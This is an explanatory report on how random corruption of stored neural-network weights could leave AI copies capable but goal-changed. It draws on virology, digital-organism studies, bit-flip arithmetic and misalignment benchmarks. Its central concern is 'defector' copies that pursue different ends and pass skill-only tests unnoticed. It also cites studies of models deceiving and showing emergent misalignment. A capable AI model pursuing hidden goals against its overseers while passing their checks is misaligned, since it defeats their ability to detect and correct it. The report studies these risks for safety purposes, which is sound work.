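# How Random Weight Corruption Changes a Neural Network's Behaviour: Neutral, Destructive and Goal-Changing Mutations

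## Mutations, their effects and populations of AI copies

Random weight corruption is an accidental change to the numbers, called weights, that determine how a trained neural network behaves. Neural networks are the programs behind today's chatbots and AI agents, and their weights are stored in large files that people copy from machine to machine. Occasionally a memory chip, disk or network link alters part of a file. Engineers have studied these accidents mainly to learn how reliable hardware must be, so their experiments usually measure whether the network still gives right answers. Much less work bears on whether corruption could leave a network as capable as before but working towards a different goal.

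### Weights, training and copying

A network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers x₁, x₂, x₃, … from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …), and passes on a number that depends on the total. Each weight therefore sets how strongly one unit influences another. Large language models, the networks that produce text and computer code, have billions of weights, and some have more than a trillion.

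Training sets a network's weights automatically, starting from random numbers. A program runs the network on an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model is first trained to predict the next word or word fragment in passages of text. Later training rewards the answers and actions that the developers prefer. Grammar, facts, programming skill and any goals the model has are all stored in the same list of numbers, with no labels to show which numbers encode a goal.

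Running a trained model normally does not change its weights. A company that serves a model to many customers loads the same file onto many machines. If one machine gets a multiplication wrong, an answer may be wrong, but the next calculation starts from the same weights. If the error is in the stored file, however, every machine that loads the file runs the altered network, and copying the file also copies the error. The error persists until somebody compares the file with a good one and replaces it.

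This kind of inheritance makes the comparison with biology worth pursuing. A mutation here is a random, unintended change to stored weights that later copies inherit, whether it alters one binary digit or adds a little noise to every weight. The word is already used in neuroevolution, a branch of computer science that breeds networks by random variation and selection. *TRON* (2026), for example, uses "weight mutation" for an operation that multiplies weights by random factors and then adds small random numbers to them. Unlike hardware faults, these mutations are deliberate and become less likely as a network's accuracy rises.

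### The question of accidental defectors

A large population of AI copies loaded from one file might cooperate easily because they all have the same goals. The question is whether random corruption alone, with no attacker and no further training, could produce defectors, meaning copies that remain capable but consistently pursue different ends from the original model's and act against the aims the rest of the population shares. A copy that produces gibberish only needs to be repaired or replaced, but a defector could do skilled work for the wrong ends, and any copies made from it would also be defectors.

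The number of new defectors per year depends on how many heritable errors occur in the population and what fraction of them produce a defector. A very large population could accumulate so many errors that even a tiny fraction might matter, but population size would make no difference if the fraction were effectively zero. No experiment has measured that fraction directly, but biologists have spent decades measuring its nearest counterpart in living things.

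### The distribution of fitness effects

Fitness in biology is success at reproducing, and researchers usually measure it relative to an unmutated ancestor, whose fitness they set at 1. Most single mutations fall on a scale that runs from lethal (no offspring at all) through harmful and neutral to beneficial. The distribution of fitness effects is how often random mutations fall at each point on that scale. *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (Altenberg, 2015) uses the term this way and includes all four kinds of mutation.

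Measuring such a distribution without bias is hard because the worst mutations are missing from natural samples. One remedy is to create the mutations deliberately, as Sanjuán, Moya and Elena did in 2004 with vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. They built 91 clones with one mutation each and measured their fitness in competition experiments, according to *Fraction of spontaneous mutations that are deleterious*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological quantities. *The Fitness Effects of Random Mutations in Single-Stranded DNA and RNA Bacteriophages* reports that 40% of the mutations in this virus were lethal and that the surviving mutants lost an average of 13% of their fitness.

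Visher, Whitefield and colleagues (2016), in *The Mutational Robustness of Influenza A Virus*, repeated the exercise on influenza. A script chose substitutions at random, with the number in each of the virus's eight genome segments proportional to the segment's length. The team counted a mutation as lethal only if three separate attempts to grow the virus failed, or if the virus that grew no longer contained the mutation. Of 95 mutations across the genome, 30 were lethal. The team then grew each surviving mutant together with the original virus in human lung cells and tracked which became more common. The survivors' mean fitness relative to the original virus was 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Nonlethal mutations that altered a protein ranged from 0.26 to 1.12, so a few may have been slightly beneficial, although the assay is not sensitive enough to support firm conclusions about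 values close to 1.

The results in bacteria are very different. Robert, Ollion and colleagues (2018), in *Mutation dynamics and fitness effects followed in single cells*, disabled DNA repair in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* to speed up mutation, and grew the cells in more than a thousand microscopic channels, each closed at one end. The cell at the closed end stayed there through every division however poorly it grew, which removed natural selection from the experiment. A microscope photographed the channels every four minutes for three days, while the cells accumulated about 20,000 mutations. Roughly 1% of the mutations were lethal. The rest slowed growth by an average of 0.31%. Most had almost no effect, and only 0.3% of all mutations cut the growth rate by more than 30% without killing the cell. The team detected no mutation that improved growth by more than 20%, as expected in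 a strain already growing about as fast as it could.

A random mutation is thus about 30 times more likely to kill an influenza virus than a bacterium. Visher and colleagues attribute the sensitivity of viruses to their small, compact genomes, in which nearly every letter has a function. Cells have spare copies of genes and alternative chemical pathways. Size alone does not establish that a neural network's weights are redundant, so a large network may not tolerate mutations as well as a bacterium does, even though it has far more weights than a bacterium has letters of DNA.

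In this report, "mutational spectrum" means the distribution of effects that random weight changes have on a network's behaviour. Geneticists often use the term for the mix of mutation types, meaning which DNA letters replace which others, and how often. Strains can differ greatly in this mix and still have similar distributions of effects. One strain studied by Robert and colleagues produced a single type of substitution more than 99% of the time, yet its distribution of fitness effects did not differ substantially from that of the other strains.

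Something close to a distribution of fitness effects exists for AI. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) collected 568 experiments in which researchers removed or substantially modified one component of a network's design, and compared the resulting changes in performance with data for nine organisms. The AI distribution leans towards harm and has heavy tails, much like the biological ones. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the biological curves were reconstructed from published summary figures. Researchers also chose which components to alter, whereas an error in a stored weight is random and a far smaller change than removing a component.

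### Mutational robustness

Mutational robustness is the tendency of a system to go on working as before when it mutates. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) gives a definition that carries over to networks without difficulty. Take a genome g with fitness f(g), and call every genome one mutation away a neighbour. Choose a tolerance t. The robustness of g is then

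R(g) = (number of neighbours g′ with |f(g′) − f(g)| < t) ÷ (number of all neighbours).

For a network stored as N binary digits, the neighbours could be the N versions that differ from it in one digit. Robustness under this definition depends on the choice of f and t. Researchers often set t at the level of measurement noise, so less precise measurements lead them to count more mutations as neutral.

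Ordinary software is fairly robust to random changes in its code, despite its reputation for failing when one character is wrong. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) reports the effects of random mutations to the code of 22 programs, 14 of them production software. More than 30% of the mutations were neutral, meaning the altered program still passed all its tests. This result held across programming languages and depended only weakly on how much of the code the tests covered.

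Digital organisms are small programs that copy themselves inside a computer, with occasional copying errors that their offspring inherit. In *Genome complexity, robustness and genetic interactions in digital organisms* (1999), researchers introduced millions of mutations into two classes of these programs. Wilke and Adami's *Interaction between directional epistasis and average mutational effects* describes the sample as 87 genomes that had evolved in a complex environment, where programs were rewarded for performing logical operations, and 87 descendants of these that had then adapted to a simpler one. On average, a single mutation did less damage to the complex programs than to the simple ones.

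Inherited errors also accumulate, so the combined effect of several mutations matters too. In the simplest case, which Wilke and Adami start from, each mutation independently has a probability s of being lethal, and the share of lineages still alive after n mutations is (1 − s)ⁿ. About 15% of lineages would survive five mutations at the influenza figure of 31.6%, compared with about 95% at the bacterial figure of 1%. Real mutations interact, however, and in the 1999 experiments combinations usually did less harm than expected from multiplying their separate effects. In the bacteria, the rate of lethal mutations stayed constant however many milder ones a cell already had.

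Living things may owe part of their robustness to a long history of error-prone copying. In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen analysed this in short RNA molecules that must fold into a given shape. Each molecule has 54 neighbours that differ from it by a single mutation, and on average 12 of them fold correctly. An evolving population drifts towards molecules with more such neighbours, about 15.7 on average, because their offspring are more often functional. This drift occurs only when population size multiplied by mutation rate is large. Neural networks normally have no such history, because training adjusts one network rather than breeding it from generations of miscopied ones. Any robustness they have must therefore come mostly from other sources, and the biological percentages cannot replace measurements on networks.

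### Why reproductive fitness is the wrong scale

Another problem with the analogy is that biologists measure a mutation's effect on reproduction. An organism must function to reproduce, so a lethal mutation is not passed on. But a weights file is copied by people and scripts, which can copy a ruined network as easily as a good one. Selection happens only when somebody tests a model and discards it, so the mutations it removes depend on what the test covers.

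A mutation can destroy a digital organism's most complex function without stopping it from copying itself. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started 50 populations from a program that could only copy itself. They rewarded programs with extra running time for performing logic functions, and gave the largest reward for EQU, which compares two strings of binary digits and marks the positions where they agree. EQU evolved in 23 of the populations. In one of these, the team took the first program that could perform EQU and replaced each of its 60 instructions in turn with a blank. Thirty-five of the replacements destroyed EQU, but 32 of those left the program able to copy itself.

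The mutation that first produced EQU in that program also eliminated AND, a function the parent had performed. A change to a single instruction had therefore altered what a working program did. This mutation was atypical, however, because it came at the 111th genetic step in a line that had been under selection throughout, and it depended on the mutation just before it. No single mutation in the original ancestor could produce even the simplest of the rewarded functions.

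Whether such a change counts as good or bad depends on the reward. Lenski and colleagues calculate that 20 of the 23 mutations that first gave rise to EQU would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded. The fitness effect of a viral mutation similarly depends on the host, so *Quantifying the strength of viral fitness trade-offs between hosts* includes only mutations measured in at least two host environments, 153 in total.

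For AI copies, the obvious substitute for fitness is a score on tests of skill, such as answering questions or writing code. These tests can distinguish a working model from a wrecked one, but a mutant with different goals would count as neutral if it scored as well as the original. A logic function is also much simpler than a goal, and losing a logic function is not the same as acquiring a new goal. To find defectors among the apparently neutral mutants, an experimenter would have to measure what each model uses its abilities for, separately from how well it performs. Operators who tested only for skill would keep copying defectors along with the other models.

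## What a random change to a weight is

Flipping one bit can leave a weight almost unchanged or multiply it by 2¹²⁸. Random noise can instead change every weight at once. Experimenters have used all of these as models of corruption, so we can compare their results only once we know what each experiment did to the weights.

### Heritable errors and passing errors

A chip running a language model handles both fixed weights and activations, the intermediate results it calculates from a particular input. An error in an activation disappears once the model has finished its answer. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, simulated both kinds of error in three open language models. They imitated a computation error by flipping a bit in an activation just after the model had calculated it, and a memory error by flipping a bit in a weight just before the model used it.

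A wrong weight does more widespread damage than a wrong activation. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and apply the same weights to every token. A wrong weight therefore distorts part of the result for every token, while a wrong activation at first affects only one. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) traced an example of each in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*. The weight error spread to the entire output of the next layer, while the activation error stayed within one token's numbers, and a normalisation step, which rescales those numbers to a standard size, then masked it.

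Not every memory error is heritable. An error in one machine's working memory, rather than in the weights file, lasts only until the machine reloads the weights, and other machines inherit it only if somebody copies the weights from that memory. Huang and colleagues also flipped bits in the key-value cache, which holds a model's intermediate results for the text so far. Those errors disappear with the cache when the conversation ends.

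None of the fault-injection experiments lets an error pass from copy to copy. Sun and colleagues, for example, flip two bits of a weight before each run and flip them back afterwards. This hardly matters for measuring behaviour, because a network with a wrong weight does the same calculation whether the error came from the file or from the experimenter. But an inherited error would be present from the start of a run, and in some of Huang and colleagues' trials the error appeared only after the model had read the question with correct weights. Their trials with weight errors from the reading stage onwards are a better guide to heritable damage.

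Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* that flipping bits in weights or activations misses much of what happens in a real GPU, the type of processor that runs most language models. So they flipped bits in the registers used by running GPU instructions. Roughly 15% to 30% of runs crashed, hung or gave a wrong result after one flip, depending on the model, and more than 75% did after eight. Over 90% of the crashes and hangs came from attempts to use invalid memory addresses.

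Their objection applies well to transient errors but only weakly to heritable ones, because a weight is a number to multiply by, and corrupting it does not send the processor to the wrong address. The high crash rates in these experiments are therefore weak evidence about the effects of mutations to stored weights.

### The kinds of change in the experiments

The smallest mutation is a single flipped bit. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 112 billion single-flip mutants, which are its neighbours in the earlier definition of robustness. An experimenter can sample them at random to estimate what fraction still work.

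Sun and colleagues' weight errors are double flips, which change two bits of the same weight together. There are 120 ways to choose two bits out of 16, and 15 of them include any given bit. A double flip therefore has a 12.5% chance of hitting the most dangerous bit, twice the 6.25% chance for a single flip.

A third model gives every stored bit the same small probability p of flipping, independently of the others. A file of N bits then has Np flips on average, and the chance that a copy has none is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−Np). If p were one in 100 billion, copies of the 7-billion-weight network would have 1.12 flips on average, and about a third of them would have none. This model suits a large population because it allows for copies with several errors.

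Weight noise changes all the weights at once. Each weight w becomes w + σε, where σ is the noise scale and ε is a random number drawn separately for each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 68% of weights move by less than σ, and about 95% by less than 2σ.

### All 16 flips of one weight

Many language models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit S, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. If the exponent bits spell the whole number E and the fraction bits spell F, the stored value is normally

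(−1)^S × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128).

The closest BF16 number to 0.02 has S = 0, E = 121 and F = 36, which gives 2⁻⁶ × 1.28125, or about 0.02002. Its bits are 0 01111001 0100100. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by a power of two, and flipping one from 1 to 0 divides the weight by a power of two. The table numbers the bits from 15 on the left to 0 on the right.

| Bit | Part of the number | Effect of the flip | New value |
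|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | sign | reverses the sign | −0.0200 |
| 14 | exponent | multiplies by 2¹²⁸ | 6.8 × 10³⁶ |
| 13 | exponent | divides by 2⁶⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 12 | exponent | divides by 2³² | 4.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 11 | exponent | divides by 65,536 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | exponent | divides by 256 | 0.00008 |
| 9 | exponent | multiplies by 16 | 0.3203 |
| 8 | exponent | multiplies by 4 | 0.0801 |
| 7 | exponent | divides by 2 | 0.0100 |
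| 6 | fraction | adds 0.0078 | 0.0278 |
| 5 | fraction | subtracts 0.0039 | 0.0161 |
| 4 | fraction | adds 0.0020 | 0.0220 |
| 3 | fraction | adds 0.0010 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | fraction | subtracts 0.0005 | 0.0195 |
| 1 | fraction | adds 0.0002 | 0.0203 |
| 0 | fraction | adds 0.0001 | 0.0201 |

Half of the possible flips, those of bits 7 to 0, change the weight by 50% or less. Flipping any of bits 13 to 10 reduces it practically to zero, which removes one connection out of billions. Flipping the sign bit changes it from 0.02 to −0.02, and flipping bit 9 or bit 8 increases it to 0.32 or 0.08. Flipping bit 14, the top exponent bit, turns 0.02 into about 7 × 10³⁶. A weight that large dominates the unit's total unless its input is zero.

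The same is true of other weights. Every BF16 number between −2 and 2 has 0 as its top exponent bit. Flipping any other bit leaves the top bit at 0, so the new value is also between −2 and 2. Nearly all of a language model's weights are in that range, and for each of them only one of the 16 possible flips can produce a value outside it. For a weight between 1 and 2, that flip sets all eight exponent bits to 1, which BF16 reserves for infinity and NaN ("not a number").

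If bits 14 and 13 flip together, the change to bit 13 partly undoes the change to bit 14, but the weight of 0.02 still becomes about 4 × 10¹⁷.

### Other number formats

FP16 also has 16 bits, but only five are exponent bits and ten are fraction bits. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies a weight of 0.02 by 65,536, which gives about 1,300. That is still far outside the normal range of weights, but about 5 × 10³³ times smaller than the BF16 result. FP32 has eight exponent bits like BF16, so its worst flip is just as large. A random flip is half as likely to hit the top exponent bit, because each weight has 32 bits instead of 16.

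Developers often compress weights to 8-bit or 4-bit integers to save memory. Each group of weights then shares a scale, and each weight equals its integer times that scale. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.1. With 8-bit integers from −128 to 127, one step is about 0.0008, and the integer 25 represents 0.02. Flipping the top bit changes 25 to −103, which moves the weight to −0.08. With 4-bit integers from −8 to 7, one step is about 0.014, and the nearest integer to 0.02 is 1. Flipping the top bit changes 1 to −7, which moves the weight to −0.1. Neither flip takes the weight outside the range the group already covered.

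Compression also removes the smallest mutations. Flipping the lowest bit of a BF16 weight of 0.02 changes it by 0.6%, but the same flip in its 4-bit version changes the integer from 1 to 0, which deletes the connection.

The shared scale is a weak point in this protection, because compressed models usually store it as a floating-point number. If 128 four-bit weights share a 16-bit scale, one stored bit in 33 belongs to the scale. In FP16, flipping the scale's top exponent bit from 0 to 1 would multiply all 128 weights by 65,536. An experiment that flips bits only in the integers misses this error.

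The spectrum of mutations therefore depends first on the storage format and then on the network. The same model stored in BF16 and in 4-bit integers behaves almost identically when intact, but random bit flips produce very different sets of mutants from the two files. Measurements by Huang and colleagues agree with the arithmetic, ranking integers as the most resilient format, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16.

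### Putting the noise on one scale

A noise scale of 0.005 means little without the size of the weights. A more useful figure is the relative size of the noise,

r = σ ÷ typical weight,

where the typical weight is the root mean square, the square root of the average squared weight. For a typical weight of 0.02, noise with σ = 0.005 has a relative size of 25%. The 0.02 is an assumption made for illustration, and real layers vary.

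Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise with σ = 0.005 to estimate how often it improves a language model on a task. They used 0.001 to 0.003 in RandOpt, a method that searches for such improvements. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, also used the same absolute noise size for every weight, to find how far a model can move in a random direction before its scores collapse.

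Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, scaled the noise to each layer. For each layer, they drew random noise with the same norm (the square root of the sum of squares) as the layer's weights, multiplied it by a factor α and added it to the weights. In a layer of n weights with typical size w, the weights have norm w√n, and noise of scale σ has a norm of about σ√n. The ratio of the noise's norm to the weights' norm is α, so α is about σ/w, which is already the size of the noise relative to the weights. They stopped at α = 0.5 because models were completely broken beyond it.

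| Experiment | Noise as the study gives it | Relative size for a typical weight of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Gan and Isola, RandOpt | σ from 0.001 to 0.003 | 5% to 15% |
| Gan and Isola, frequency of improvements | σ = 0.005 | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues, scores of Qwen2.5-7B | σ from 0 to 0.007 | 0% to 35% |
| Chen and colleagues, statistical test | σ = 0.01 | 50% |
| Peng and colleagues | α up to 0.5 | up to 50% |

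Chen and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile on this scale. In their tests, the coding score of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, falls to zero by σ = 0.006. Yet they conclude with 99% confidence that, at σ = 0.01, more than 90% of random directions leave the same model's score on a set of harmful requests unchanged. The two tests measure different abilities, which could explain part of the discrepancy. But they also describe the score on harmful requests as constant only up to 0.001, and say that the test covered noise scales up to 0.003. The 0.01 figure may not be on the same scale as the rest, so the individual scores are a safer basis for comparison.

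Comparisons between Peng and colleagues and the other papers are also approximate. If a model's typical weight were 0.01 instead of 0.02, the percentages for Gan and Isola and for Chen and colleagues would double, while Peng and colleagues' would stay the same. Absolute noise also disturbs layers unequally, because it is proportionally larger in layers with small weights.

Rounding matters little at these noise scales. Adjacent BF16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a noise scale of 0.005 is about 41 steps. If the noise were much smaller than half a step, rounding would leave most weights of this size unchanged.

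### One flip and noise in billions of weights

Weight noise moves a model much farther in weight space than a small bit flip does, even though both can change each affected weight only slightly. Flipping the last fraction bit of one BF16 weight of 0.02 moves the model by 0.00012 along a single dimension. Adding noise with σ = 0.005 to 7 billion weights moves it by about 0.005 × √(7 billion), or 418, which is more than three million times as far.

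In a unit with 4,000 inputs of typical size 1 and weights of typical size 0.02, the products mostly cancel if their signs are random, and their sum is typically about 0.02 × √4,000, or 1.3. Noise with σ = 0.005 adds a random error of about 0.005 × √4,000, or 0.3, which is again 25% of the original value. Every unit in the network receives an error of this relative size, so each layer adds new errors to those passed on from the layer before. By contrast, the small flip changes one unit's sum by about 0.0001 and leaves every other unit's weights intact.

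Like a small flip, a flip of the top exponent bit changes only one weight, but that weight then dominates any sum it enters. Noise almost never does this to a single weight, because a normal distribution very rarely produces values many standard deviations from its mean. A model that tolerates 25% noise therefore may not tolerate every flip, and one that survives thousands of single small flips may not survive noise in all its weights.

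### What real storage errors resemble

An accident in memory or storage normally changes some bits and leaves the rest intact, so bit flips model it much better than noise does. Even frequent flips do not resemble weight noise, at least in BF16. Changing 1% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model would take about 70 million flips, and more than 4 million of them would hit a top exponent bit. In 8-bit integers, where no flip of a weight leaves the group's range, frequent flips would look more like noise. Ordinary copying does not add a small, normally distributed error to every weight, so the noise experiments are mainly useful for exploring what other models exist near the original.

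The flip experiments are not fully realistic either. Much of the memory in modern GPUs has an error-correcting code, which stores extra check bits so that the hardware can find and repair a single flipped bit. Sun and colleagues assume that this protection is complete, so they test only double flips in weights. Huang and colleagues mainly test single flips and note that not all GPUs and on-chip memories have full protection. If Sun and colleagues are right, the hardware would repair the errors studied in single-flip experiments before they did any harm.

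Double flips are an imperfect replacement. The most common error-correcting codes can detect two flips but cannot repair them, so the machine would usually report an error instead of continuing with a wrong weight. The two flips can also fall in different weights. A code that covers 64 bits at a time protects four BF16 weights together, and two flips at random positions in such a block hit the same weight only 24% of the time. The experiments put both flips in one weight, which raises the chance of changing a single weight drastically and ignores milder damage to two weights.

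These experiments don't include larger errors. Huang and colleagues leave out flips that span several memory words, citing the much larger number of cases to test. But storage damage can affect whole blocks, and a faulty disk sector of 4,096 bytes holds 2,048 BF16 weights. All of these experiments create errors on purpose, so they can show what a given error does to a model. None measures how often each kind of error occurs in real weight files, so the mix of errors that a population of copies would inherit is still unknown.

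## When a changed model counts as neutral, broken or changed in its goals

Classifying a mutated model requires measuring its capability separately from the goals its actions serve. An operator who measures only success at the intended task cannot tell an incapable model from a capable one with the wrong goal, because both fail.

### Capability and goals as separate measurements

Researchers first drew this distinction for agents whose weights were intact but whose surroundings had changed. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that had learned to collect coins in a game. In new levels, it was still good at completing the level but did not reliably go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines this kind of failure as one where the model still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal.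 A model that lacks those capabilities has a capability failure instead.

The same scheme works for mutations, which change the weights instead of the surroundings. In the table below, a degraded model still does useful work but is worse than the original at something, such as refusing dangerous requests.

| Capability | Same ends as the original | Altered behaviour, no consistent new ends | Consistent new ends |
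|---|---|---|---|
| About the same | neutral | degraded | goal-changing |
| Lower, but still useful | degraded | degraded | goal-changing |
| No useful work | destructive | destructive | impossible, because pursuing an end takes ability |

In practice the two measurements interfere with each other. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that in real settings a wrong goal may often lead to a capability failure. For example, a model that no longer aims to fix software will score badly on a software test and look as if it has only lost capability.

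### Neutral on one test, changed on another

A mutation is neutral only on a particular test. The clearest evidence comes from *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), which compared 16-bit models with compressed copies. On seven benchmarks, six compression schemes changed overall accuracy by only 0% to 2%. Yet all but the gentlest scheme changed many individual answers, with up to 13.6% going from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would make that count 43% larger on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

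Accuracy holds steady because the changes nearly cancel. The model gives each option a probability, and the gap between the top two is smaller when its answer is wrong. For the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the average gap on MMLU was 0.43 for wrong answers and 0.76 for right ones. A small disturbance therefore changes wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

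Suppose the original model had answered 600 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. The compressed copy would get 30 of those 600 wrong and change its answer on 53 of the other 400. If a third of those 53 changes landed on the right option, the copy would gain about 18 correct answers, and accuracy would fall by only 1.2 percentage points even though 83 answers had changed. Dutta and colleagues found that usually more than a third of changed wrong answers become correct, which brings the two scores even closer.

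The hidden changes can matter in longer tasks. The same model's score for open-ended conversation fell from 7.43 to 7.02 out of 10, and the 4-bit copy ignored instructions and rambled more often. But Dutta and colleagues treat changed answers only as a warning, because they may do no harm in a given use.

Compression and random weight corruption disturb a model's choices in much the same way. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured 802 altered copies of 19 models, some compressed and some with random weight noise. For a given overall change in the output probabilities, compression shifted the gap between the two most likely tokens 91.5% to 100.5% as much as noise did. Noisy models, like compressed ones, are therefore likely to change some answers even when their accuracy holds steady, although these measurements don't show what happens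 when a single weight becomes enormous.

Felicio also found that the total variation between two models gives a simple estimate of how often their most likely next token differs. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the models' next-token probabilities, averaged over a text. The share of positions where the most likely token differs is typically about 1.05 times the total variation, so a total variation of 0.04 means that the models' top choices differ at roughly 4% of positions.

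A model can thus count as neutral when judged by accuracy but as changed when judged by its distance from the original. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added increasing noise to six models and measured their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the originals, another standard distance between probability distributions. All six kept their accuracy while the divergence stayed below 0.01. Above that, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the divergence.

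If a changed model and the original give identical probabilities on a set of prompts, they cannot have different goals on those prompts. A large distance between their probabilities shows that something has changed, but the cause could be lost knowledge, a new writing style or a new goal.

### Four conditions for a goal-changed model

A mutated model counts as goal-changed if it meets four conditions:

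1. **Kept capability.** It can still do skilled work.
2. **Different ends.** Its actions favour outcomes that the original's do not.
3. **Consistency.** It favours them across unrelated situations.
4. **Guided action.** In tasks with many steps, it chooses and adjusts its steps to bring them about.

Capability belongs in the definition because a model that cannot act effectively cannot pursue any goal. But a model may also score low because of its new goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven intact models for pieces of writing and told them that a sponsor would fund some cause if the work won a competition. When the cause was harmful, the models wrote worse, and blind judges preferred their work in only 40.5% of decided comparisons with work that had no cause attached. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) offers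 a partial remedy, which is to infer a model's abilities from subtasks and then measure how fully it uses them on the whole task. The condition should therefore require that a model be able to do skilled work, without requiring its exam score to stay the same.

A mutant counts as changed in its goals only if its goals differ from the original's, because intact models already behave oddly at times. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found that before any alteration their eight models gave deceptive answers to 46% to 70% of the prompts designed to test for deception. A mutant that deceives at the same rate as its original therefore does not count as changed.

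Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because the same behaviour fits many goals. For example, a tennis player who wants to win may play identically to one who wants to win by a wide margin. Comparing a mutant with its original avoids part of this problem, because an experimenter can show that the two models differ without identifying either one's goal exactly. But the experimenter still has to find a situation where the models choose differently, just as the tennis players might when choosing between a safe narrow win and a risky large one.

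Consistency distinguishes a new aim from a higher rate of mistakes, but intact models are not very consistent themselves. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1.2 million choices from five models that were supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no such task. The context changed how much of one outcome a model would trade for another by a median factor of 2.47. A fair standard is therefore that the mutant's choices differ from the original's in the same direction across most situations, and by more than the original's own choices vary. Requiring a difference in every situation would be too strict, since a model with a new aim might act on it only when it has an opportunity.

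The best argument for requiring guided action is that a model can have orderly preferences that do not motivate it. Zhou and Ackerman used each model's choices between pairs of outcomes to build a ranking that predicted 94.4% of its other choices. They then offered the models outcomes from the top or bottom of their own rankings as a reward for good writing. Writing done for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of decided comparisons, no better than chance. Urging the models to make an effort produced the better text 76.8% of the time.

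One objection is that this experiment tested only whether a model tries harder, and a preference could affect which action a model chooses without improving its prose. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice on donations. Another objection is that a model can do serious harm without a plan, for instance by giving every patient dangerous advice. An operator should care about such a model, but it would not be a defector, because it is not working towards anything.

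### Whether current models have goals to change

Sceptics doubt that present models have stable goals. If they are right, a mutation would have to create a goal instead of altering one. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for this view. It argues that a language model produces one token after another, and that very few of the possible systems that evolve step by step also steer towards a fixed aim, so developers have to train that property in. In tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, a larger share of the errors was random when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

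Studies of preferences add to the doubt. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models express in short answers and in long ones. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several hidden rankings predict a model's choices better than a single ranking does.

The opposing evidence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, who asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Trhlik and colleagues also found some consistency, since context changed the details of the rankings but not the broad order between categories of outcome.

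Both sides may be partly right, because a model's goal in a given task usually comes from its instructions. An agent told to maximise profit can do so by following the instruction, without its weights encoding profit as a goal. A mutation might change whose instructions the model follows, or which ones it ignores, even if the original had no lasting goal of its own. The four conditions still apply, because they compare what two models do under the same instructions. Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, so newer agents may be more consistent.

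### Judges of alignment and coherence

The most common way to score misbehaviour is to have a second language model rate each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for coherence. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* to study misbehaviour that follows narrow training. Under the usual rule, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish, so that a broken model is not mistaken for a misaligned one.

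The share of answers counted as misaligned depends heavily on the judge and the scoring rules. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules about borderline scores, and the misaligned share ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on harmless but unusual material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on toilet humour, 4.5% did. A 5% share of misaligned answers is therefore weak evidence that a mutant has a new goal.

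A single rate also doesn't show which kinds of misbehaviour occur. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE, which uses 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They applied it to 104 retrained models and compared the results with each model's share of misaligned answers to eight standard questions. For each pair of models with identical shares, they took the behaviour on which the two differed most. The median of these differences was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible result. Models retrained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions but had become more discriminatory.

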